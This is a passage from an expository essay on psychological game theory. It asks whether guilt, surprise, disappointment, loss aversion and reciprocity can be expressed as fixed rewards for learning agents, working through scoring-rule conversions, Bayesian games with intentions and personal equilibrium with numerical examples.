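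The guilty trustee with forced trust falls outside the convex class because the function he wants to maximise, 14 − 14q + 10q², is convex rather than concave. He has no reason to randomise, so a fixed reward for grabbing can reproduce his best policy, but it cannot reproduce his ranking of policies, which puts always grabbing first, always sharing second, and sharing with probability 0.7 below both. For objectives that are not convex, Zahavy and colleagues' method still gives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value.

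### Functions of distributions and policies

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways to write an objective. As in standard 2, one is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Three of their classes correspond to different kinds of belief-dependent utility, although the examples in the last column are inferences from their results.

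| The objective assigns a number to | How it values a policy | Belief-dependent example |
|---|---|---|
| each history | averages the numbers | guilt, when the history determines q |
| the distribution over histories | uses the number directly | surprise, when the recipient predicts the policy |
| the whole policy | uses the number directly | wanting to seem trustworthy to someone who has read the program |

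The first two rows differ in whether the designer applies a nonlinear function before or after averaging. Suppose flowers earn 1, chocolates earn 0, and the function is 2x(1 − x). If the designer applies it to each history, the result is always 0 because x is either 0 or 1. If the designer averages first, x is p and the result is 2p(1 − p), the value of surprise under commitment.

Subramani and colleagues prove that no function of histories can reproduce certain objectives of the second kind. Their example is an agent that wants a particular trajectory to occur with probability at least one half and does not care how far the probability exceeds that. A reward that favours the trajectory would lead the agent to make it as likely as possible. Convex Markov decision processes also belong to the second row, but they require the function to be convex.

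Economics has a related idea. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), Segal and Sobel let preferences over material consequences depend on the equilibrium distribution over actions, and this approach can reformulate the original psychological games with simultaneous moves. An agent in a convex Markov decision process instead chooses the distribution that enters its own objective, so it acts under commitment.

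The third row matters when an observer cares about what an agent would have done. Suppose a truster has read two trustees' programs, one that would share and one that would grab, but is not allowed to trust either trustee. In both cases the history is "she stays out" and the trustee receives 5. A trustee who wants her good opinion prefers the sharing program. A function of the whole policy can express this preference, but no function of the distribution over histories can. The same is true of Alice's preference about a state the agent never reaches.

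This freedom makes objectives harder to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive classes is tractable in general. They restrict their comparison to stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, and say that many but not all of their results extend to policies that use the history. They prove that two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they have the same distribution over histories. This equivalence can fail for policies that use the history, as it does for the honest and dishonest mixtures in the announcement example. A truster who cares whether trustees keep their word would therefore need to know more about a policy than its action frequencies.

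## Replacing beliefs with reports, extra players or types

In both the gift argument and Rabin's argument, the designer can change a player's payoffs but not the game form. If the designer can also add moves or players, the recipient of the gift could, for example, state in advance what he expects, and the sender's reward could then depend on that statement instead of the recipient's belief.

Kolpin (1992), in *Equilibrium refinement in psychological games*, attempted a general conversion of psychological games into standard ones. He considered only the kind of game that Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti had studied, where the only beliefs that affect utility are those held before play begins. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call his work pioneering as a proof of concept but find its assumptions "too convoluted to be practical". They knew of no other article on the general question when they wrote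 their 2020 survey, though they describe a simpler conversion that works for some games.

### A recipient who reports what he expects

In the simpler conversion, the modeller adds a fictitious move in which the observer reports a probability. The modeller rewards him by a proper scoring rule, which makes his expected reward highest when he reports his true belief. The other player's utility then depends on the report instead of the observer's belief.

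In the surprise gift example, b is again the recipient's probability for flowers, and r is the probability he reports. The quadratic score, a proper scoring rule, pays him 1 − (1 − r)² if he gets flowers and 1 − r² if he gets chocolates. The last column shows his average payment when b is 0.7.

| Report, r | Payment after flowers | Payment after chocolates | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
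| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

For any b, the average is 1 − b(1 − b) − (r − b)². Misreporting by 0.2 therefore lowers the average by 0.04, and he does best by reporting b.

The sender now gets 1 − r from sending flowers and r from sending chocolates. If r is below 1/2, she sends flowers for certain, but then he should have reported 1. If r is above 1/2, she sends chocolates for certain, and he should have reported 0. So r must be 1/2, and he reports 1/2 only if she sends each gift with probability 1/2. This is also the equilibrium of the psychological game.

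It matters that the scoring rule is proper. Suppose the modeller instead paid him r after flowers and 1 − r after chocolates. With b = 0.7 he would report 1, because his average payment rises with r whenever b is above 1/2. In the basic game the sender would still send flowers half the time. But if flowers save her 0.4, she is willing to randomise only when his average report is 0.7, and he is willing to make such reports only when b is 1/2. She would then send flowers with probability 1/2, rather than 0.7 as in the psychological game. The quadratic score gives the right answer, because he reports 0.7 only when p is 0.7.

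The sender's reward is now a fixed function of the gift and the report, which are both events in the history. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument, which used a theorem about games with one active player. The converted game has two active players, and such a game may have only equilibria in which they randomise, as rock-paper-scissors does.

The conversion also works for a sender who has published her program. The recipient reads p and reports r = p, so the sender's average reward is 2p(1 − p). No fixed reward on gifts alone can produce this curve. The sender's value is still an average over histories, but the probability of each report now depends on her policy.

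Battigalli and Dufwenberg state that the equivalence requires the sender to believe that the recipient is rational. They also mention that experimental subjects may find a quadratic score hard to understand. Suppose recipients report any probability above 1/2 as 1, and flowers again save the sender 0.4. If a recipient's true belief is 0.6, he reports 1. A sender who cares about his belief gets 0.8 from flowers and 0.6 from chocolates, so she sends flowers. If her reward uses his report instead, she gets 0.4 from flowers and 1 from chocolates, so she sends chocolates.

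The conversion suits image concerns particularly well, because observers form the relevant beliefs after the action. The survey gives an example based on Bernheim's 1994 theory of conformity. Each person has a favourite brightness of clothing t, spread evenly between 0 and 2, and chooses a brightness c to wear. Her utility is

−(t − c)² − (1 − t_c)²

Here t_c is the average t that observers attribute to someone wearing c, and 1 is the fashionable value. In one equilibrium everybody wears 1. A person with t = 0.4 loses 0.36 by conforming, but she would lose 1 by wearing her favourite if observers assume that anyone who does not wear 1 has a t of 0 or 2.

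To convert this game, the modeller lets an observer report an estimate r of t after seeing c and subtracts (r − t)² from his payoff. His best report is the average t given what he has seen, so r can replace t_c. He has no reason to distort his report, because nobody acts after he reports.

In the conversion, the modeller must also specify what observers know. If observers eventually learned everyone's t, clothing would reveal nothing further and people would wear their favourites. Modellers of traditional games leave out what a passive spectator learns at the end because it never affects the prediction, but they have to include it once the spectator has a move.

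### Reports that influence behaviour

A report that affects what happens next can fail to match the belief. Suppose the sender in the gift game now sees the report before choosing. She sends chocolates after any report above 1/2 and flowers after any report below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, but assume she sends flowers. The recipient does best by reporting 1/2, which earns him 0.75, even though he is then certain that flowers are coming. If he reported 1, she would switch to chocolates and he would earn nothing.

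In the trust game, the truster has a stronger motive to misreport, because she can gain by making the trustee feel guilty. Suppose an experimenter forces her to trust. Half of trustees have θ = 0.5 and share only if q is above 0.8. The other half feel no guilt and always grab. In the psychological game, a correct q cannot exceed 0.5, because at most half of trustees would share. Everyone therefore grabs, and q is 0.

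In the converted game, the truster reports r as a whole percentage. The trustee sees the report, and his guilt from grabbing is 10θr. The truster also receives the quadratic score.

| Truster's report | Who shares | Average payoff from the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | nobody | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | nobody | 0 | 0.75 |
| 81% | trustees with θ = 0.5 | 5 | 0.65 |

The truster reports 81 per cent, although she knows that only half of trustees will share. To prevent this, the modeller would have to multiply the score by about 14.5, and an accurate forecast would then be worth more than anything either player can earn in the game. A trustee in the psychological game would also discount an inflated claim, because his guilt depends on what he thinks she really expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg raise a similar worry about experiments that show one player's stated belief to the other.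 A truster who knew that the trustee would see her stated belief would have a reason to lie if she expected him to believe her.

The modeller can hide the report, so the trustee has to guess it, as he had to guess q. The truster then can't influence him by overstating it. But if she dislikes risk, she may understate it, because a low report pays more when he grabs and she gets nothing else. The guilt formula must also exclude her score, or the trustee would feel guilty about spoiling her forecast.

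We can also add a third player, a forecaster who has no stake in the trust game and receives only the score. His hidden report replaces q in the trustee's utility. In equilibrium everyone's beliefs are correct, so the forecaster reports what the truster expects and the conversion meets standard 4. Outside equilibrium, his report can differ from the truster's expectation. Suppose the trustee has θ = 1 and telephones the truster, which raises her q from 0.2 to 0.9, while the forecaster doesn't hear the call and still reports 0.2. The original trustee shares after the call, but in the converted game he grabs because he knows the forecaster missed it.

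### Predictions about the world

A similar device works for a single agent whose reward depends on its own belief about the state. In the tiger problem, suppose a designer wants the agent to become sure where the tiger is. If b is the probability the agent gives to the tiger being behind the left door, the designer could set the reward to max(b, 1 − b), which is 0.5 when the agent considers both doors equally likely and 0.85 after one growl. An ordinary POMDP does not allow this, because its reward depends only on the state and the action.

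The designer can instead let the agent guess "left" or "right" at every step, alongside its usual action, and give a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The guess must have no other effect. The agent picks the likelier side, so its expected reward from guessing is exactly max(b, 1 − b).

Araya-López and co-authors studied POMDPs with belief-dependent rewards, while Spaan and co-authors added prediction actions to ordinary POMDPs. Satsangi and co-authors showed that the two formats are equivalent when the belief-dependent reward is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it is the maximum of several linear functions of the belief. The designer adds one prediction action for each linear function and sets the action's reward in each state so that its expected reward equals that function.

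Convexity is needed because the agent chooses the prediction with the highest expected payment, and the highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards. Suppose a designer wants the agent to stay uncertain and sets the reward to min(b, 1 − b), which peaks at b = 0.5. At b = 0.85 this reward is 0.15, but if the designer offers two predictions with expected payments b and 1 − b, the agent takes the better one and gets 0.85. Changing the payments does not help, because an agent that chooses its prediction cannot lose on average by learning more, while an agent with this reward loses on average whenever it learns something useful.

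Getting the lower of the two lines requires a prediction from someone who wants the agent's payment to be small. The gift's recipient has roughly this role, because he is paid for predicting well and the sender gains when he predicts badly.

Matching a smooth convex reward exactly takes infinitely many possible predictions, but a few usually come close. Under the quadratic score, a truthful forecaster earns 1 − b(1 − b) on average, which is a smooth convex function of b. If he can report only in tenths, his average score falls by at most 0.0025.

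### Types with intentions

Bayesian games already gave economists a standard way to represent beliefs. Each player has a type, which encodes private information and beliefs about the other players' types. In *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2020) ask how far types can replace the explicit beliefs of psychological game theory.

One example is a student whose teacher asks her a yes-or-no question. She has no idea of the answer, but a classmate might know it. She gets 5 for a correct answer, −2 for passing, and −5 for a wrong answer if the classmate doesn't know the answer either. If he does know it, a wrong answer is more embarrassing and she gets −15. Guessing is worth 0 on average if he doesn't know the answer and −5 if he does, so she guesses in the first case and passes in the second. If she thinks he knows the answer with probability m, guessing is worth −5m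 on average, so she guesses when m is below 0.4.

An ordinary Bayesian game can represent a student whose utility depends on a classmate's beliefs. The state of the world includes the correct answer, the classmate's type includes his belief about the state, and the student's utility depends on the classmate's type.

Surprise does not fit this format, because the recipient's belief is about the sender's action and the states do not include actions. Adding actions to the states conflicts with the definition of equilibrium. To test for an equilibrium, the modeller asks whether each type would do better with a different action. If a type is defined partly by sending flowers, it cannot send chocolates, so the question makes no sense.

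Bjorndahl and colleagues solve this by distinguishing the action a player intends from the action she takes. The intended action is part of her type, so other players can have beliefs about it. She can change her actual action without changing her type. Utility may depend on both actions, and in equilibrium the two must match.

Suppose the sender of the gift has two possible types, F and C, which are identical except that F intends flowers and C intends chocolates. The recipient assigns probability b to type F. Either type gets 1 − b from sending flowers and b from sending chocolates. At b = 0.7, a type-F sender would rather send chocolates, so she would not do what she intends. Both types are content to do what they intend only when b is 1/2, so the recipient's uncertainty about the sender's type replaces the coin toss.

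With only one type of sender, no equilibrium exists, because the recipient is then certain of the sender's intention, whatever it is, and the sender would rather send the other gift. Ordinary Bayesian games with finitely many actions and types always have an equilibrium if players can randomise, but Bjorndahl and colleagues show that games with intentions may have none.

An earlier version, *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016), proves that for every psychological game of the original 1989 kind there is a Bayesian game with intentions that expresses the same preferences. The equilibria of the psychological game correspond to a special class of equilibria in the Bayesian game. The types implicitly contain beliefs about beliefs, so the modeller does not have to write them down, and a small set of types is sometimes enough.

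This conversion produces a new kind of game rather than a fixed reward on histories, because a history contains actual actions but not intended ones. A designer could record the intended action in the state, but, as with recording p, the reward would not make the agent follow the record. Intentions and actions match in equilibrium by definition, but they need not match for a learning agent that only maximises reward.

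Battigalli and Dufwenberg use types for another purpose, to let players revise their views of one another's intentions. Two types of truster may have the same tastes and factual information but different plans and different expectations of the trustee. Suppose one type expects sharing with probability 0.9 and trusts, while the other expects it with probability 0.2 and stays out. A trustee who is trusted can infer that the truster is the first type, and feel guilt based on her higher expectation. The equilibrium concepts in the 1989 and 2009 papers do not allow such revisions.

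### Statements in place of probabilities

*Language-based Games* (2013), an earlier paper by the same three authors, proposes a more general framework. Utility depends on a situation, a complete list of the statements that are true in some formal language. A player can prefer one situation to another only if the language can describe the difference between them. A language that describes only actions gives a traditional game, while one that also has statements such as "Alice believes that Bob will propose" can give a psychological game.

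In their main example, Bob wants to propose to Alice only if it will surprise her. If she expects a proposal, he would rather wait.

| | Bob proposes | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice expects a proposal | 0 | 1 |
| Alice does not expect a proposal | 1 | 0 |

If Alice's beliefs were represented as probabilities, Bob's utility would have the same form as the gift sender's. He would get 1 − α from proposing and α from waiting, where α is the probability Alice assigns to his proposing. Bjorndahl and colleagues argue that people's expectations often come in a few levels, such as "unlikely" or "certain", and that these are enough to represent many psychological effects.

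With coarse beliefs, however, a Nash equilibrium may not exist. In the simplest version, Alice expects a proposal only if she is certain of one. If Bob is sure to propose, she expects it and he would rather wait. If he proposes with any lower probability, she does not expect it, so he strictly prefers to propose. No probability of proposing is therefore an equilibrium. With α in place of the two levels, his utility changes gradually and a fair coin toss is an equilibrium. The paper still proves that, under mild conditions, some strategies are rationalisable, which roughly means that a player could justify them by reasoning about what other rational players might do.

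In this setting the reporting construction can create an equilibrium that the original game lacks. Suppose Alice now "expects" a proposal when she gives it a probability of at least 0.9. Bob's problem is the same as before, so there is still no equilibrium. Now let Alice answer "yes" or "no" to whether she expects a proposal. A "yes" adds 1 to her payoff if Bob proposes and subtracts 9 if he doesn't, and a "no" leaves her payoff unchanged. She says "yes" when her probability is above 0.9, says "no" when it is below, and is indifferent at exactly 0.9. If Bob proposes with probability 0.9 and Alice says "yes" half the time, neither can gain by changing. The converted game therefore has an equilibrium, but only because Alice can randomise her answer at 0.9, whereas in the original game a probability of 0.9 always counts as expecting a proposal.

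### One decision problem for each expectation

In *Common Belief in Rationality in Psychological Games*, Perea (2025) treats a psychological game as a collection of one-person decision problems, without adding moves or players. In the trust game, each value that the trustee might assign to q gives him an ordinary choice between 10 and 14 − 10θq. Battigalli and Dufwenberg similarly point out that when a player's utility depends on someone else's belief and not on his own plan, he can treat that belief like any other unknown fact and use standard methods to find his best choice.

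The theory still needs a way to determine which expectations are reasonable. Perea uses common belief in rationality, meaning that every player is rational, believes that the others are rational, believes that the others believe this too, and so on. A procedure then eliminates choices and second-order expectations in rounds.

Suppose everyone knows that θ is 0.3. Grabbing gives the trustee at least 14 − 3 = 11, so the first round eliminates sharing. The truster can then no longer expect him to share, which eliminates trusting. Finally, the trustee can no longer think q is above 0. Each round uses only ordinary payoff comparisons, although the payoffs vary with q.

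With θ = 1 the procedure eliminates much less. The trustee could reasonably share, if he thinks she expects it, or grab, if he thinks she doesn't, and the truster cannot rule out either. (He could narrow this down by drawing an inference from her decision to trust, but that requires more than common belief in rationality before play.)

Perea's method helps with reasoning about a psychological game, but it does not produce a fixed reward. Each decision problem has its own payoffs, so a designer would still need to know which problem the trustee faces.

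### Are psychological games still necessary?

Some economists have concluded that psychological game theory is unnecessary because a suitable choice of utilities can turn its games into standard ones. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that this confuses formalism with reality. In their view, the reality is the players' true utilities and the true game form, which an experimenter can design and control. If the recipient of a gift has no action to take, a model in which he submits forecasts for money misdescribes the situation, even when it predicts the sender's behaviour correctly. They add that nobody has shown that every interesting psychological game has an equivalent standard game.

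The misdescription matters when predicting the effect of a change in the rules. In the experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes, people could leave with 9 dollars so that a stranger never learned there had been money to divide. A modeller can easily invent a report of what the stranger expected to receive, but an experimenter who actually asked him would reveal the money and so remove the option people were paying for.

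The reply is less convincing as an argument against conversion itself, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg do not use it that way. They accept that converting a problem can make known techniques and results available, as it does elsewhere in mathematics. They also point out that converting in the other direction can be useful. An adviser may want a good reputation only because it will bring her future work. She has no belief-dependent motive, but a model in which she simply likes having a good reputation can replace a much longer model of her career.

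Two lines of work avoid invented reports. *Expectation vs. Reality* makes each player's utility a function of beliefs as well as actions and computes equilibria directly from that definition. Battigalli and Generoso (2025), in *Games with Noisy Signals About Emotions*, let players observe imperfect signals of one another's emotions. Many emotions depend on beliefs, so a trustee who sees the truster's disappointment may learn something about what the truster had expected. Such signals are part of the real game form, so including them in a model does not misdescribe the situation.

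The objection about false descriptions is weaker for someone who designs learning agents, because the designer can build the extra player. A forecasting program that earns a quadratic score can predict each gift, and the sender's reward can be a fixed function of the gift and the forecast. But the forecast has to match what the recipient expects. If the program has data on a thousand of the sender's gifts and the recipient has seen only three, the sender learns to choose gifts that the program doesn't predict, and the recipient may find her choices predictable or may be surprised by all of them.

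## Utility that depends on one's own expectations

In the guilt and surprise examples, utility depends on someone else's expectations. People also compare results with their own expectations. Most people who fail to win a million dollars are not disappointed, because they never expected to win. Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote the contrasting case of a poker player who was about to win a million dollars when his opponent drew a lucky card.

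Simple guilt needs only a small change to become a model of disappointment. The agent's utility is

own payoff − θ · max(own expected payoff − own payoff − k, 0)

Here θ is the agent's sensitivity to disappointment, and k is a tolerance, so a shortfall of up to k causes no disappointment. The expected payoff is based on the agent's beliefs before play began. It depends partly on what the agent planned to do, a feature called own-plan dependence. Anxiety about an uncertain future is also own-plan dependent, because the future depends partly on one's own plans.

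### A sure amount or a bet

Battigalli and Dufwenberg show the consequences with a single player. She can bet, which gives her 2 or 0 with equal probability, or stay, which gives her x for certain, where x is between 0 and 1. She expects x if she plans to stay and 1 if she plans to bet. A plan is rational if she still wants to carry it out given the expectation it creates.

Suppose first that she has no tolerance (k = 0), that θ is 2 and that x is 0.6.

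| Her plan | Staying is worth | Betting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stay (she expects 0.6) | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Bet (she expects 1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

If she planned to stay, losing the bet would leave her 0.6 short of what she expected, so she stays. If she planned to bet, staying would leave her 0.4 short for certain, so she bets. Both plans are therefore rational. In general, staying is a rational plan when x is at least 2/(2 + θ), and betting is a rational plan when x is at most (2 + θ)/(2 + 2θ). These ranges overlap for every θ above 0.

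No fixed reward on outcomes can give her both preferences, because each action leads to the same outcomes in both rows. Rabin's argument about the opera and the boxing match had the same form, but it required a second player whose expectations could differ, while this example requires only one person. Her two rational plans are worth 0.6 and 0, whereas if an ordinary decision problem has several optimal plans, they must be equally good, at least for an agent that remembers its past actions.

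With some tolerance, the opposite can happen. The conditions become

- stay: x ≥ (2 + θk)/(2 + θ)
- bet: x ≤ (2 + θ − θk)/(2 + 2θ)

Let x and k both be 1/2. The condition for staying reduces to 2 ≥ 4, so staying is never a rational plan. The condition for betting reduces to θ ≤ 2, so neither plan is rational when θ is above 2.

At θ = 4, a player who planned to stay expects 0.5. The shortfall from a failed bet is within her tolerance, so betting is worth 1 and she bets instead. A player who planned to bet expects 1. Disappointment from a failed bet then reduces her utility by 4 × 0.5 = 2, so betting is worth 0. Staying is within her tolerance and worth 0.5, so she stays instead. Her only rational plan is to bet with probability 2/θ, which is 1/2 here. She then expects 0.75, and betting and staying are both worth 0.5. As with the gift, a fixed reward cannot make randomising the only optimal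 policy.

### Why her preferences change over time

Suppose the player with θ = 4 could commit in advance to betting with probability p. Her expectation would be 0.5 + 0.5p, and her utility would be 0.5 + 0.5p − p², which reaches its maximum of about 0.56 at p = 1/4. But if she only plans to bet with probability 1/4, she comes to expect 0.625. At that expectation, betting is worth 0.75 and staying is worth 0.5, so when the time comes she wants to bet for certain.

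The disappointed player's tastes and information have not changed. While she is planning, her expectation changes with the plan, but it is fixed by the time she acts. The sender with a published program and the sender with a private plan each faced one of these problems, whereas she faces both in turn. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, finds both effects in a general model of people who get utility from their beliefs about the future. Their expectations can be self-fulfilling, and the people themselves can be inconsistent over time even if their preferences are the same in every period.

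Guilt towards another person does not cause this problem, because the trustee's plan does not change the truster's expectation q. He may revise his estimate of q when she trusts him, but he can foresee that and allow for it in his plan. He can therefore work backwards from the end of the game, as in ordinary game theory, and he will want to carry out the resulting plan. The exception is when the truster can predict his policy, because q then changes with his plan until he acts.

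Own-plan dependence can also produce implausible predictions, which may count against a formula. Suppose a man can either leave a woman with 1 or let her choose between 2 for each of them and wrecking everything, which leaves her with 0. If she is sure he won't let her choose, and plans to wreck everything if he does, she expects 1. If he then lets her choose, carrying out her plan would disappoint her. If disappointment makes people aggressive, she might wreck everything because she planned to. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith avoid this in their model of anger by comparing her earlier expectation with the most she can still get, which is 2, so she has no reason to be angry.

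### Personal equilibrium

Economists have studied this structure most closely as loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) measure gains and losses relative to what a person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of 60,000 dollars and gets 50,000 feels a loss, even if she earned less before. Kőszegi and Rabin also compare each result with every outcome the person thought possible, not just with the average. For someone who expected an even chance of 0 or 100, receiving 50 feels partly like a gain compared with 0 and partly like a loss compared with 100.

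A personal equilibrium is a plan that a person wants to carry out in every situation it covers, once she expects its consequences. It is the rational plan from the betting example, with a different utility. Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at 1 and knows the price p in advance. On top of this ordinary utility, she counts each gain once and each loss λ times, with λ = 3.

| Her expectation | Buying is worth | Not buying is worth | She buys if |
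|---|---|---|---|
| To buy | 1 − p | p − 3 | p is below 2 |
| Not to buy | (1 − p) + 1 − 3p = 2 − 4p | 0 | p is below 0.5 |

At any price between 0.5 and 2, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that a person who can choose her plan will choose the best one that she would carry out, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. Here that means buying if the price is below 1. They prove that when nothing is uncertain and gains and losses count in proportion to their size, as they do here, the preferred personal equilibrium is always the option with the highest ordinary utility. An ordinary reward can therefore reproduce it in such cases.

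This changes when the price is uncertain. Suppose λ is 9 and the shoes are equally likely to be free or to cost 0.5. Her only personal equilibrium is to buy at both prices. Her expected ordinary utility is 0.75, but comparing the price she pays with the price she might have paid lowers her expected utility by 1, to −0.25. She would be better off never buying, which would give her 0, but she can't make that plan because she knows she would take the shoes if they were free.

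A designer can record the part of an expectation that comes from the environment. With λ = 3 again, suppose the shopper expects the shoes to be free with probability s and far too expensive otherwise. If the price is unexpectedly in between, she will pay up to 0.5 + 0.5s. That is 0.55 when s is 0.1 and 0.95 when s is 0.9, because a higher s makes her more attached to the idea of having the shoes. A reward that uses s can reproduce this. But when the shoes cost 0.8 for certain, the market does not determine whether she expects to buy them.

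### Choices made long in advance

Someone who buys insurance usually learns much later whether she needed it. By then she has got used to her choice and expects its consequences. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-dependent risk attitudes*, therefore introduced the choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, in which the expectation is whatever the chosen option implies. The person compares options as if she were committing to one, so her earlier plans don't matter and each option has a single value:

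V(f) = Σ f(x) · u(x) + Σ Σ f(x) · f(y) · μ(u(x) − u(y))

Here f(x) is the probability of outcome x, and u is ordinary utility. The double sum compares each outcome x she might get with each outcome y she might have expected. The function μ (mu) leaves gains unchanged and multiplies losses by λ.

If u equals the money received and a bet pays 2 with probability p and otherwise 0, then V = 2p − 2(λ − 1)p(1 − p). When λ = 2, V = 2p². A bet with an even chance of paying 2 is then worth 0.5, although it pays 1 on average.

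*A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* (Masatlioglu and Raymond, 2016) relates these preferences to two older alternatives to expected utility. In rank-dependent utility, a person distorts probabilities according to how the outcomes rank. In quadratic utility, the value of a lottery is a sum over pairs of outcomes, with each pair weighted by the product of its two probabilities. The paper proves that a preference fits both theories exactly when it has the form above with λ between 0 and 2.

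Outside that range, the person sometimes prefers a lottery that is plainly worse. With λ = 3, for example, a free ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning 10 adds 1 to her average winnings but lowers her average gain-loss utility by 1.8, so she turns it down. Many applications of loss aversion nevertheless set λ at 2 or higher.

Inside the range, someone with λ = 2 makes the same choices as a person who feels no gains or losses but squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. This second person treats an even chance of 2 as a one-in-four chance, so she also values it at 0.5. The revealed-preference objection has some force here, because we cannot tell from choices between lotteries whether someone dislikes losses or is pessimistic about probabilities.

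Neither description is expected utility unless λ is 1, in which case gains and losses cancel out and expectations have no effect. Suppose λ is 2 and an agent can take either 0.5 for certain or an even chance of 2 or 0. Both options are worth 0.5. If the agent tosses a private coin to choose between them, it gets 0.5 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time. Under the formula, this mixture is worth 0.375. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that a loss-averse person of this kind never prefers a mixture of two equally good lotteries to the lotteries themselves. Under any reward on outcomes, the coin toss is worth the average of the two options, as the independence axiom requires.

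A designer who knows the odds can still give the agent a reward of 0.5 for placing the bet and none for its result. This meets standard 1, since it reproduces the value of each option on its own, but the agent is then indifferent to the coin toss, so standard 2 fails. The problem remains if the gain-loss function has a different shape. For example, if it squares each difference before weighting losses by λ, and u is money, V becomes the average payoff minus (λ − 1) times the variance. Rewards on histories can't generally reproduce a penalty on variance either.

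The evidence for this formula is mixed. Masatlioglu and Raymond point out that it implies a pattern of probability distortion that conflicts with much of the experimental literature. They also show that earlier models of disappointment, which compare a result with a single number such as the lottery's average utility, coincide with it in general only when the person maximises expected utility. Researchers often cannot distinguish these models by asking people what sure amount they value as much as a two-outcome lottery, so attitudes to randomising would be a better test.

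### Storing the expectation in the state

An obvious repair is to add the expectation to the state as a number e. In the betting example with θ = 2 and no tolerance, the reward becomes

payoff − 2 · max(e − payoff, 0)

This is a fixed function of the augmented state. If the designer sets e to 0.6, an agent that is offered 0.6 for certain stays, and if the designer sets e to 1, the agent bets. Each choice matches the corresponding rational plan. But if the designer sets e to 0.7, the agent stays and is disappointed every time, whereas an agent that knew it would stay would have expected 0.6.

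Now suppose the agent can set e itself. It sets e to 0, so that nothing can disappoint it and its reward is just the money. It then bets, because betting is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.6. Kőszegi and Rabin prove for their own utility that a lower reference point makes a person happier with any given outcome. Their model also counts gains, so an agent could raise its reward without limit by lowering e.

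To prevent this, the designer has to require e to equal the average payoff that the agent's policy produces. This constrains the policy and e together, and whether the agent has met the constraint cannot be determined from a single history. After a bet that pays 0, the true expectation may have been 1 or, if the agent usually stays, close to 0.6. The same constraint appears in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*. If a player's intended action is her reference point, the rule that intended and actual actions must match corresponds to personal equilibrium. Battigalli and Dufwenberg likewise describe rational planning as an equilibrium within one person.

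Penalizing the agent for inaccurate forecasts does not enforce the constraint. Suppose the designer subtracts a multiple of the squared difference between e and the payoff. With a multiple of 0.1, the agent still sets e to 0 and bets, for a total of 0.8. With a multiple of 5, it no longer gains much by understating e, but even a perfect forecast of the bet's average misses the result by 1 every time. Because the bet is risky, it incurs an average penalty of at least 5 whatever the forecast, so the agent always stays.

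The running total that repaired some risk-sensitive tasks avoids this problem because it records rewards already received, so the agent can change it only by earning something. A designer could also define e as the average of past payoffs, which would make the reward a fixed function of the history. But the average would respond slowly to news. An agent that learns today that its bets will pay twice as much would still compare the results with last month's. It would also have a reason to avoid large early payoffs, because they raise the standard for later ones.

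A separate forecaster rewarded by a proper scoring rule works better, as it did for the gift. The agent takes the forecast of its payoff as given. In equilibrium, the forecast is correct and the agent's policy is optimal given that forecast, so the policy is a rational plan in the original sense. This setup is a game between two learners, and it has the same multiple solutions as the original problem. With x = 0.6, if the forecast starts at 0.7, the agent stays and the forecast falls to 0.6. If the forecast starts at 0.9, the agent bets and the forecast rises to 1.

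## Reciprocity towards actions and towards intentions

A disappointed person compares what she got with what she expected. A reciprocal person wants to be kind to those who are kind to her and unkind to those who are unkind, and to judge someone's kindness, she may need to know what he expected. Some theories of reciprocity include such expectations, while others consider only the other person's options. A fixed reward can reproduce some of these theories much better than others.

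### How kind is an action?

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, adapted Rabin's measure of kindness to games in which players move in turn. My kindness to you is

the payoff I believe I am giving you − the midpoint between the most and the least I believe I could have given you

*Modelling Kindness* (2018) calls this midpoint the "equitable payoff". (Rabin's own version also rescales the result.) A reciprocal player's utility is then

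own payoff + Y · (own kindness to the other) · (the other's kindness)

where Y is the weight she puts on reciprocity. The product is positive when both are kind or both are unkind.

Consider again the game in which player 1 either stays, leaving player 2 with 5, or reaches. If he reaches, player 2 either takes (9 for her, 1 for him) or gives (1 for her, 9 for him). Let p be the probability that he assigns to her taking. He then believes that reaching gives her 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p. The midpoint between this and 5 is 3 + 4p, so the kindness of reaching is

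(1 + 8p) − (3 + 4p) = 4p − 2

Reaching is kind if p is above 1/2 and unkind if p is below 1/2. Her own kindness is −4 if she takes and 4 if she gives, because the midpoint between 1 and 9 is 5. Her two options are therefore worth

- take: 9 − 4Y(4p − 2)
- give: 1 + 4Y(4p − 2)

She prefers to give when p is above 1/2 + 1/(4Y). With Y = 1, she switches at p = 0.75. Battigalli and Dufwenberg put the switch at 1/2, which is the limit for very large Y.

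If Y is below 1/2, she always takes. If Y is above 1/2, she wants to do the opposite of whatever he is certain she will do, so she can't settle on either option. In equilibrium, she then takes with probability 1/2 + 1/(4Y). Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prefer to read such a probability as the share of people in a population who take, with each person making a definite choice.

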